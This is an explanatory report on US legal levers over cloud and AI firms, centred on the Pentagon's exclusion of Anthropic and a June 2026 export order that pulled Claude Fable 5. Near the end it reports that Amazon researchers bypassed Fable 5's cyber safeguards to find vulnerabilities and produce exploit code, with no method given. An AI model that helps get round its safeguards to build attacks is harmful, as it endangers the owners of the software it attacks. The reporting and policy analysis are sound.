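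A company can challenge an order before the special court. Yahoo challenged one under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which makes it harder for a data center operator to argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

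### The prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister a few months earlier. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

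A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are compatible, because in both Khan lost access to Microsoft's services while the court as an institution kept them. Microsoft did not say who made the decision, and the court may have preferred losing one account to putting all of them at risk.

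Washington did not need to order Microsoft to act, because sanctions of this kind forbid Americans to provide services to the person named. Violators can face heavy fines or prison. Each company has to decide for itself what it must stop, and cautious companies tend to stop more than the law requires. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, was sanctioned by the United States in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies, including Amazon and PayPal, had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

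Other governments' sanctions can also lead these companies to cut off customers. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. A cloud company can also cut off services on its own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defense ministry because it had found evidence supporting a newspaper's report that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

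### What a sovereign cloud can prevent

American cloud companies have responded to European worries by selling "sovereign" clouds, a term that covers very different arrangements. Amazon has built a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, with European staff and a German subsidiary in charge. In France, Orange and Capgemini own a company called Bleu that runs Microsoft's software in its own data centers. Google sells a version of its cloud, including its Gemini models, that runs on machines in a customer's building without an internet connection.

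| Arrangement | If Washington demands data | If Washington orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| American company's European subsidiary | The parent probably controls the data and would have to produce them. | The company could end the service. |
| The same, with keys only the customer holds | The company could produce only encrypted files, but the keys don't protect text that a model has to read. | The company could end the service. |
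| European company running American software | The American supplier may have nothing to produce if it can't log in. | Updates and support would stop; the installed system could run for a time. |
| Disconnected machines on the customer's premises | The supplier would hold almost nothing. | Updates, repairs and replacement parts would stop. |

Local staff and local storage can still stop an employee in Seattle from browsing a customer's files, and they give European regulators someone to question. But they don't change the parent company's nationality, which the CLOUD Act and sanctions law depend on.

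In April 2025, Microsoft offered European governments a contractual promise to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. A lawsuit could delay a suspension, and the threat of one from such a large American company is a real deterrent, but Microsoft would still have to obey a final judgment in the United States.

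The last two arrangements in the table protect much better against a sudden cut-off, but the software becomes outdated, and AI software does so quickly. If Washington banned further exports, the hospital running Gemini on disconnected machines would keep its model but could fall well behind within a year. That would be much less serious than an outage in the middle of a working day.

### Who operates data centers abroad

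The nationality of operators determines how many of the world's data centers American law can reach in these ways. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for data center projects and found 775, some of them only planned, in 123 countries. They used an AI search tool to locate news reports, government announcements and industry sources, then checked the entries by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The projects represent $360 billion of investment, which they use as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

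| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 percent | 48 percent | 56 percent |
| Chinese | 8 percent | 5 percent | About 0 percent |
| From the host country | 10 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| From another country | 12 percent | Negligible | About 0 percent |
| Not identified | 53 percent | 36 percent | 25 percent |

American companies run relatively few of the AI projects, but these include many of the largest. In 26 countries, they were the only operators the researchers could link to any investment. Chinese companies were the only such operators in eight countries. Every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify used American designs.

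The main uncertainty is the unidentified operators. The American share of investment would stay at 48 percent if none of them were American and rise to 84 percent if all of them were. The Chinese share is probably undercounted. The list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power for other companies' machines and so is less useful to Washington than a company that operates the machines itself.

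Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent means that about 76 percent of the world total is either in the United States or run by American companies. The 54 percent estimate covers large data centers of all kinds. Epoch AI's newer figures cover AI chips and put 72 percent in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. The same method then gives about 81 percent, assuming that American companies operate nothing in China. Washington could claim authority over this share, though host countries could also claim authority over the foreign sites.

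### The Gulf campuses

The campus planned for Abu Dhabi shows how a host country and an operator can divide control. The Emirates provide the land, permits and electricity. In return, they get computers close to their own users and a claim on the attention of American officials. They also get physical possession of the site, so Emirati authorities can inspect the buildings, cut the power or seize the machines, and no American court could stop them.

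Washington keeps control of the chip supply. Exporting advanced chips to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia requires a US license, so the Abu Dhabi campus can grow only as fast as BIS approves shipments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, the Emirati company building the campus, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use some 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts, so filling it would take dozens more approvals of that size. Even Microsoft had to get licenses for the chips in its own Emirati data centers.

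Holland & Knight's lawyers read the November 2026 rule as requiring a license for the Emirates unless every party to the transaction is preapproved. That would give Emirati companies a strong reason to win approval and keep it. The limit on rentals to Chinese companies also applies, even at sites that American companies run. BIS has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

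American operators provide daily knowledge of who uses the machines, which a license alone can't. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, the Commerce Department stressed that American companies would operate the data centers. Software is beginning to do some of this monitoring. Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use a program that can track the location of its chips for US government audits, according to Eastland.

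In a serious dispute, Washington could order American companies to withdraw their staff and stop their services, and it could refuse all further licenses. But the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates could load an open-weight Chinese model onto them within days. They could run it for years, though their hardware would fall further behind with each generation of chips they could not buy.

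## Which legal powers does Washington hold over AI companies?

Congress has never passed a law that puts the government in charge of frontier AI, so officials rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as keeping arms technology from rivals or supplying troops in the Korean War. For example, a 2018 export law lets Washington refuse licenses for chip exports to the Emirates.

| Power | What triggers it | What the government can require | Use on a frontier lab |
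|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A controlled item goes abroad, changes hands there or reaches a foreign person | A license, often with conditions | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | An end to dealings with named people or countries | Indirect: labs must refuse sanctioned customers |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | The president decides that national defense requires an order | Acceptance of the order, ahead of other customers' | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
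| Defense Production Act: information | The government needs facts about an industry for national defense | Reports, records and testimony | Reports on large training runs, from 2023 to January 2025 |
| Supply-chain exclusion | The Pentagon finds a security risk in a supplier's products | Removal of the products from its systems and its contractors' work for it | Anthropic, since March 2026 |

### Export law

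The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. BIS applies the act through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list controlled items and where each can go without a license. Even an unlisted item can need a license if the exporter knows it will help build a missile, for example, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations.

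BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as security checks at a data center or regular reports on who uses it. An exporter that doesn't accept the conditions must give up the sale. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But BIS can't use the act to make a company sell anything. The EAR exclude most software and technology that their owners have published, so they largely don't cover open-weight models.

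The rules on deemed exports apply the same controls inside the United States. If an engineer at an American chip designer shows restricted design files to a colleague who has only Chinese citizenship and no green card, the company needs a license, just as it would to send the files to China. The rule currently has less effect on the labs' work on models. The EAR don't list model weights, so a Chinese engineer in San Francisco can normally work on them without a license.

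BIS can also act without writing a general rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments. Nvidia received one in April 2025 about the H20, the chip it had designed for China, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. An article on Mondaq describes the restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 as the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to frontier models.

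### A chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose Nvidia designs an AI chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese server company ships it to a Malaysian startup's data center, so the chip never enters the United States.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment is itself a product of such technology. TSMC relies on American design software and machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip it makes. The version for AI chips applies whatever country they are going to, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026.

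The server company then has to check the chip's speed. BIS generally controls data center chips with at least 4,800 units of total processing performance, and an H100 has about 16,000.

The next step is to check the destination. Until November 2026, exporters needed licenses to ship to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security then added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will reach forbidden buyers. The server company must now apply for a license, although neither it nor its customer is American.

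If Microsoft owned the data center, the server company could ship the chip without this license, provided it sent BIS monthly reports. The exemption favors American cloud companies over local ones, which have to wait for approval. It doesn't cover large rentals to Chinese companies. If the startup later sold the server to a company in Thailand, the startup would need its own license.

TSMC must check who designed a chip before it leaves the factory. It needs a license to hand over many advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer is from a trusted country. Holland & Knight notes that Israel is not one of these countries, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption.

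The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company that breaks export rules on the Entity List, even if the company's warehouse is in Penang, where American police can't search it. A listed company can lose access to American chips and software, which would ruin most companies in this business.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies and limits on how much compute most other countries could buy. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time. A lab would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model took more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Open-weight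 models were exempt.

Chip companies and several partner countries protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. The repeal covered the control on model weights and a matching foreign direct product rule that could have applied to models trained abroad.

The published rules now control chips by destination, by whether the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country, and by how much compute a data center rents to such companies. They contain no comparable rule for models, so BIS has to restrict a model by letter. A letter lets officials respond to the dangers of a particular model, whereas a threshold such as 10^26 operations soon becomes outdated. But with a published threshold, a lab would at least know in advance which of its models it could sell abroad.

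### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. It could order an American lab to stop serving a Chinese company, or possibly a whole country. It couldn't use IEEPA to regulate a lab's dealings with American customers if no foreigner had an interest in those dealings.

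Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried its users' videos and messages.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers AI. A letter that Claude drafts is information, but the Treasury applies the exemption only to works that already exist when the parties make their deal, and a model writes each answer after the customer asks for it. Weights exist in advance, so a lab might have a better case for exempting them. However, the exemption excludes material restricted under certain export controls. The export act is therefore the safer tool for the government to use on models.

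In February 2026, the Supreme Court also limited IEEPA, holding that it does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

### The Defense Production Act

Of these laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the government direct companies. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders for military supplies, and in 2020 the government used the act to have General Motors make ventilators.

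The Pentagon could probably use the Defense Production Act to get ahead of other buyers of Nvidia chips or of computing time for Claude. Whether it could remove a lab's conditions of use is much less clear. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were such terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted a model Anthropic already supplied, and that a contract term can't defeat a law meant to override ordinary contracts. No court had to decide, because the Pentagon carried out its other threat instead. A company that willfully refuses a valid order can be fined at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab, but its managers could also go to prison for up to a year.

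The government has already used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI labs. In October 2023, President Biden invoked it to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests and the steps they took to protect model weights. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a later president could restore the reporting requirements by signing a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

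### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company relied on the Pentagon to follow these terms. It could not technically enforce them or see how the military used its model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

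In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept.

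Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. But he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal designations on March 3.

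The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military operations, because a supplier that adds its own limits gains influence over those operations without being accountable to voters. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and accused the company of seeking an "approval role" in operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that commanders face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

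Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's limits on these two uses would have barely restricted the department in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch, but objected to being labeled a security threat for insisting on contract terms. The government's own conduct helped Anthropic's case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, then called Anthropic a national security risk three days later. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

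### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the public contracts code, which Congress passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had to challenge his use of the two laws in separate courts.

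In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also concluded that section 3252 did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms, and that it gave Hegseth no authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic lost one of its claims, that Trump lacked statutory or constitutional authority to order the agencies to stop using Claude.

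The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a way of manipulating it, even if Anthropic meant well.

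The majority also found, contradicting Lin, that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges relied on the fact that the department had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since it concerned only the contract. But Michael's memo, the main justification for the designation, lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, so speech seems to have played some part.

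The evidence of a technical risk was also weaker than the label suggests. By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Lin had noted that a new version of Claude must completely replace the old one, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. This testing reduces the risk but may not catch every hidden behavior.

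Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On a broader reading, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a company could also count as a risk, because it can deny the government access.

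The Pentagon's exclusion therefore remains in force under section 4713. The department can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Under this ruling, other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it for unrelated business. It is unclear whether the ban covers tools that a contractor uses company-wide, such as accounting software with Claude built in, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether.

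On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former senior security officials supported the request, calling the designation a "sham process" in which the decision came before the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the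 court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Her injunction blocked the broadest of them, and the company later completed its record listing. The Pentagon was able to stop its own use of Claude, but it never got the contract it wanted. The threat may have had more effect on other labs. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

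### Pressure without an order

The government can often get what it wants from a company by asking. In 2026 it reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to agree. But a lab that expects to need export approvals, government contracts or help with electricity has good reason to stay on good terms with the government, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

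In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips in China in return for export licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export act forbids fees for license applications, so the legality of the deal was doubtful. But the companies had little reason to sue, because they preferred 85 percent of the revenue to none. For a later deal on Nvidia's more powerful H200, the administration set its share at 25 percent, which it would collect as an import tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, entered the United States for testing on their way to China.

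The government's stake in Intel also came out of a one-sided negotiation. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his past investments in China. Two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government the stake. The government paid for it with $8.9 billion in federal awards that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government can buy another 5 percent of the shares at a fixed price if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. This discourages Intel from selling the factories but doesn't forbid it.

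The government took similar stakes in mining companies, including 15 percent of MP Materials, which produces rare earths. In these deals, it offers a company badly needed money or permission and asks for influence in return. Competitors, taxpayers and others affected would struggle to show a court that they had the right to sue.

### What the courts can stop

The most important constitutional precedent dates from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. A president who seized a lab's data centers without a statute authorizing it would face the same objection. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay for any property it took.

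The First Amendment protects companies as well as people. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not pressure private businesses to punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that computer source code is protected speech. Labs could try to extend that protection to model weights, but the argument is harder because people write and read source code but cannot read weights as text.

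Courts have less power over export controls than over most other regulation. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which was one of the laws Lin used against the Pentagon. To overturn an is-informed letter, a lab would have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers under the act or violated the Constitution, not merely that the letter was unreasonable. Judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since 2024, which makes it somewhat easier to show that BIS exceeded its powers.

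Even a successful lawsuit can come too late. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's petition but still took more than six months to rule, and a frontier model can lose its lead in that time. A company may do better by negotiating, as Anthropic did over the export restrictions in June.

### Is this soft nationalization?

Nationalization normally means that the state takes ownership of a company. In soft nationalization, private owners keep the company while the government gradually takes over its important decisions. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that Washington would control AI labs this way rather than by buying or seizing them.

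Much evidence supports this view. The government has used an export letter to restrict a model, excluded a lab over contract terms, taken a share of chip companies' revenue and become a major shareholder in Intel. Each of these steps also affects companies it didn't target. A lab that has watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic may accept the next contract without being threatened, and nobody outside would know it had felt pressure. The former security officials expect this effect, and warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

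One objection is that the term exaggerates what the government can do. American arms makers and banks also face licensing, inspections and pressure from the government as a customer, yet few people call them nationalized. Froman's worry about sovereignty supports this objection, because a private firm was able to deny the military a use of technology that the military wanted. The government has not chosen what a frontier lab trains, appointed its managers or made it hand over its weights.

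The record also looks more like improvisation than the plan the term suggests. At a single meeting, Hegseth threatened both to compel the use of Claude and to ban it. One administration wrote a control on model weights, the next abandoned it, and a year later BIS was restricting models by letter. Actual nationalization would at least require Congress to approve a budget and would give someone clear responsibility. Private bargains with companies do neither, so people who fear government power over AI have reason to dislike these bargains even if they fall well short of nationalization.

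Soft nationalization describes Intel and Nvidia better than it describes the labs, because the chip companies gave the government shares or revenue in exchange for money or permission. The labs' position depends partly on the D.C. Circuit. If Katsas's reading of section 4713 stands, the Pentagon will be able to exclude any lab that trains its models to refuse military tasks, whatever the lab's motives. A lab could still refuse if it could afford to lose the Pentagon and some of the Pentagon's contractors as customers.

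## What happened when Washington restricted an AI model in June 2026?

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, in force since March 2026, removed Claude only from the military's systems and from contractors' work for the military. But on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and as a result no customer anywhere could use the company's two most capable models by that night.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted organizations received Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. If those safeguards failed, the public could use Mythos 5's cyber abilities. On June 2, a week before the release, President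 Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for labs to show new models to the government up to 30 days in advance.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers, found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

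According to a company source, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, like the one Nvidia had received about its H20 chip. Anthropic now needed a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

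Under the order, Americans in the United States could keep using both models, but foreign persons could not, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Online services usually collect a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship, and a Canadian engineer working in Seattle can count as a foreign person. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

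### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

Both sides agree that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until it received the letter. They disagree about how serious the problem was and whether the company had refused to deal with it.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly gave the administration's account the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei had declined, and the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work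 with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials had also told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The administration already distrusted Anthropic's judgment about who should have Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls after learning that the company had given access to a foreign organization, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that the White House said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had ended the access without needing a threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes the fear of Chinese copying as a second motive for the June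 12 letter, but Anthropic maintains that officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

According to people close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the June 9 release and heard no objection. They say that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the vulnerabilities found with it were minor and already known. The company argued that no lab can yet prevent every such bypass, so applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

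Later tests support Anthropic on the technical question. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

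Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has published none of its own. A more cautious reading of the bypass is that if outsiders got past the safeguards in a minor way within two days, somebody might later get past them in a major way. Anthropic expects that to happen eventually but thought its monitoring would catch such an attack in time. Officials didn't want to rely on that. The tests also can't show whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A company that thinks a demand is mistaken may spend hours arguing against it, and officials could reasonably see that as refusal.

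### The legal argument

Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the 2018 export act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

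Both depend on export law covering the model. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by controlling model weights, which a lab can copy and send abroad like any other file.

The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export, and all three opinions were still on its website. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control this use.

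The government's best reply may be that a model's answers matter more than access to it. Working attack code could be controlled technology, and sending it abroad would then be an export even under the old opinions. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have meant to address only such outputs. But the license requirement covered every answer, so it would also have applied to a letter drafted for a patient's family doctor.

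The letter's geographical reach is also hard to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that these models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require licenses for every foreigner in every country. The restriction could stop a Chinese agency from working through an account in Canada or Britain, but the agency might also work through an American's account, which the letter did not restrict.

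Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

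Kessler's defense is stronger for section 744.22 than for section 4817. The 2018 act lets BIS impose an interim control by notifying a single company, but only on technologies that the government has identified as emerging. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for identifying them. They also asked whether models still on sale had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

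The practical reason for skipping these steps is speed. If the bypass had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, a public rulemaking would have taken months and shown attackers where to look. Urgency can justify a temporary order, but it does not show that the agency has the authority to issue one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the action "baffling", given how willing the administration was to loosen other export controls.

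The only court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded the export act and other laws. Its complaint described Fable 5 as "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), although the model had been available for only three days. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so BIS could make the same claim again and a lab could still contest it.

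### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing it. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

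Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the version with more safeguards, because anyone could sign up for it. The government had approved every recipient of Mythos 5.

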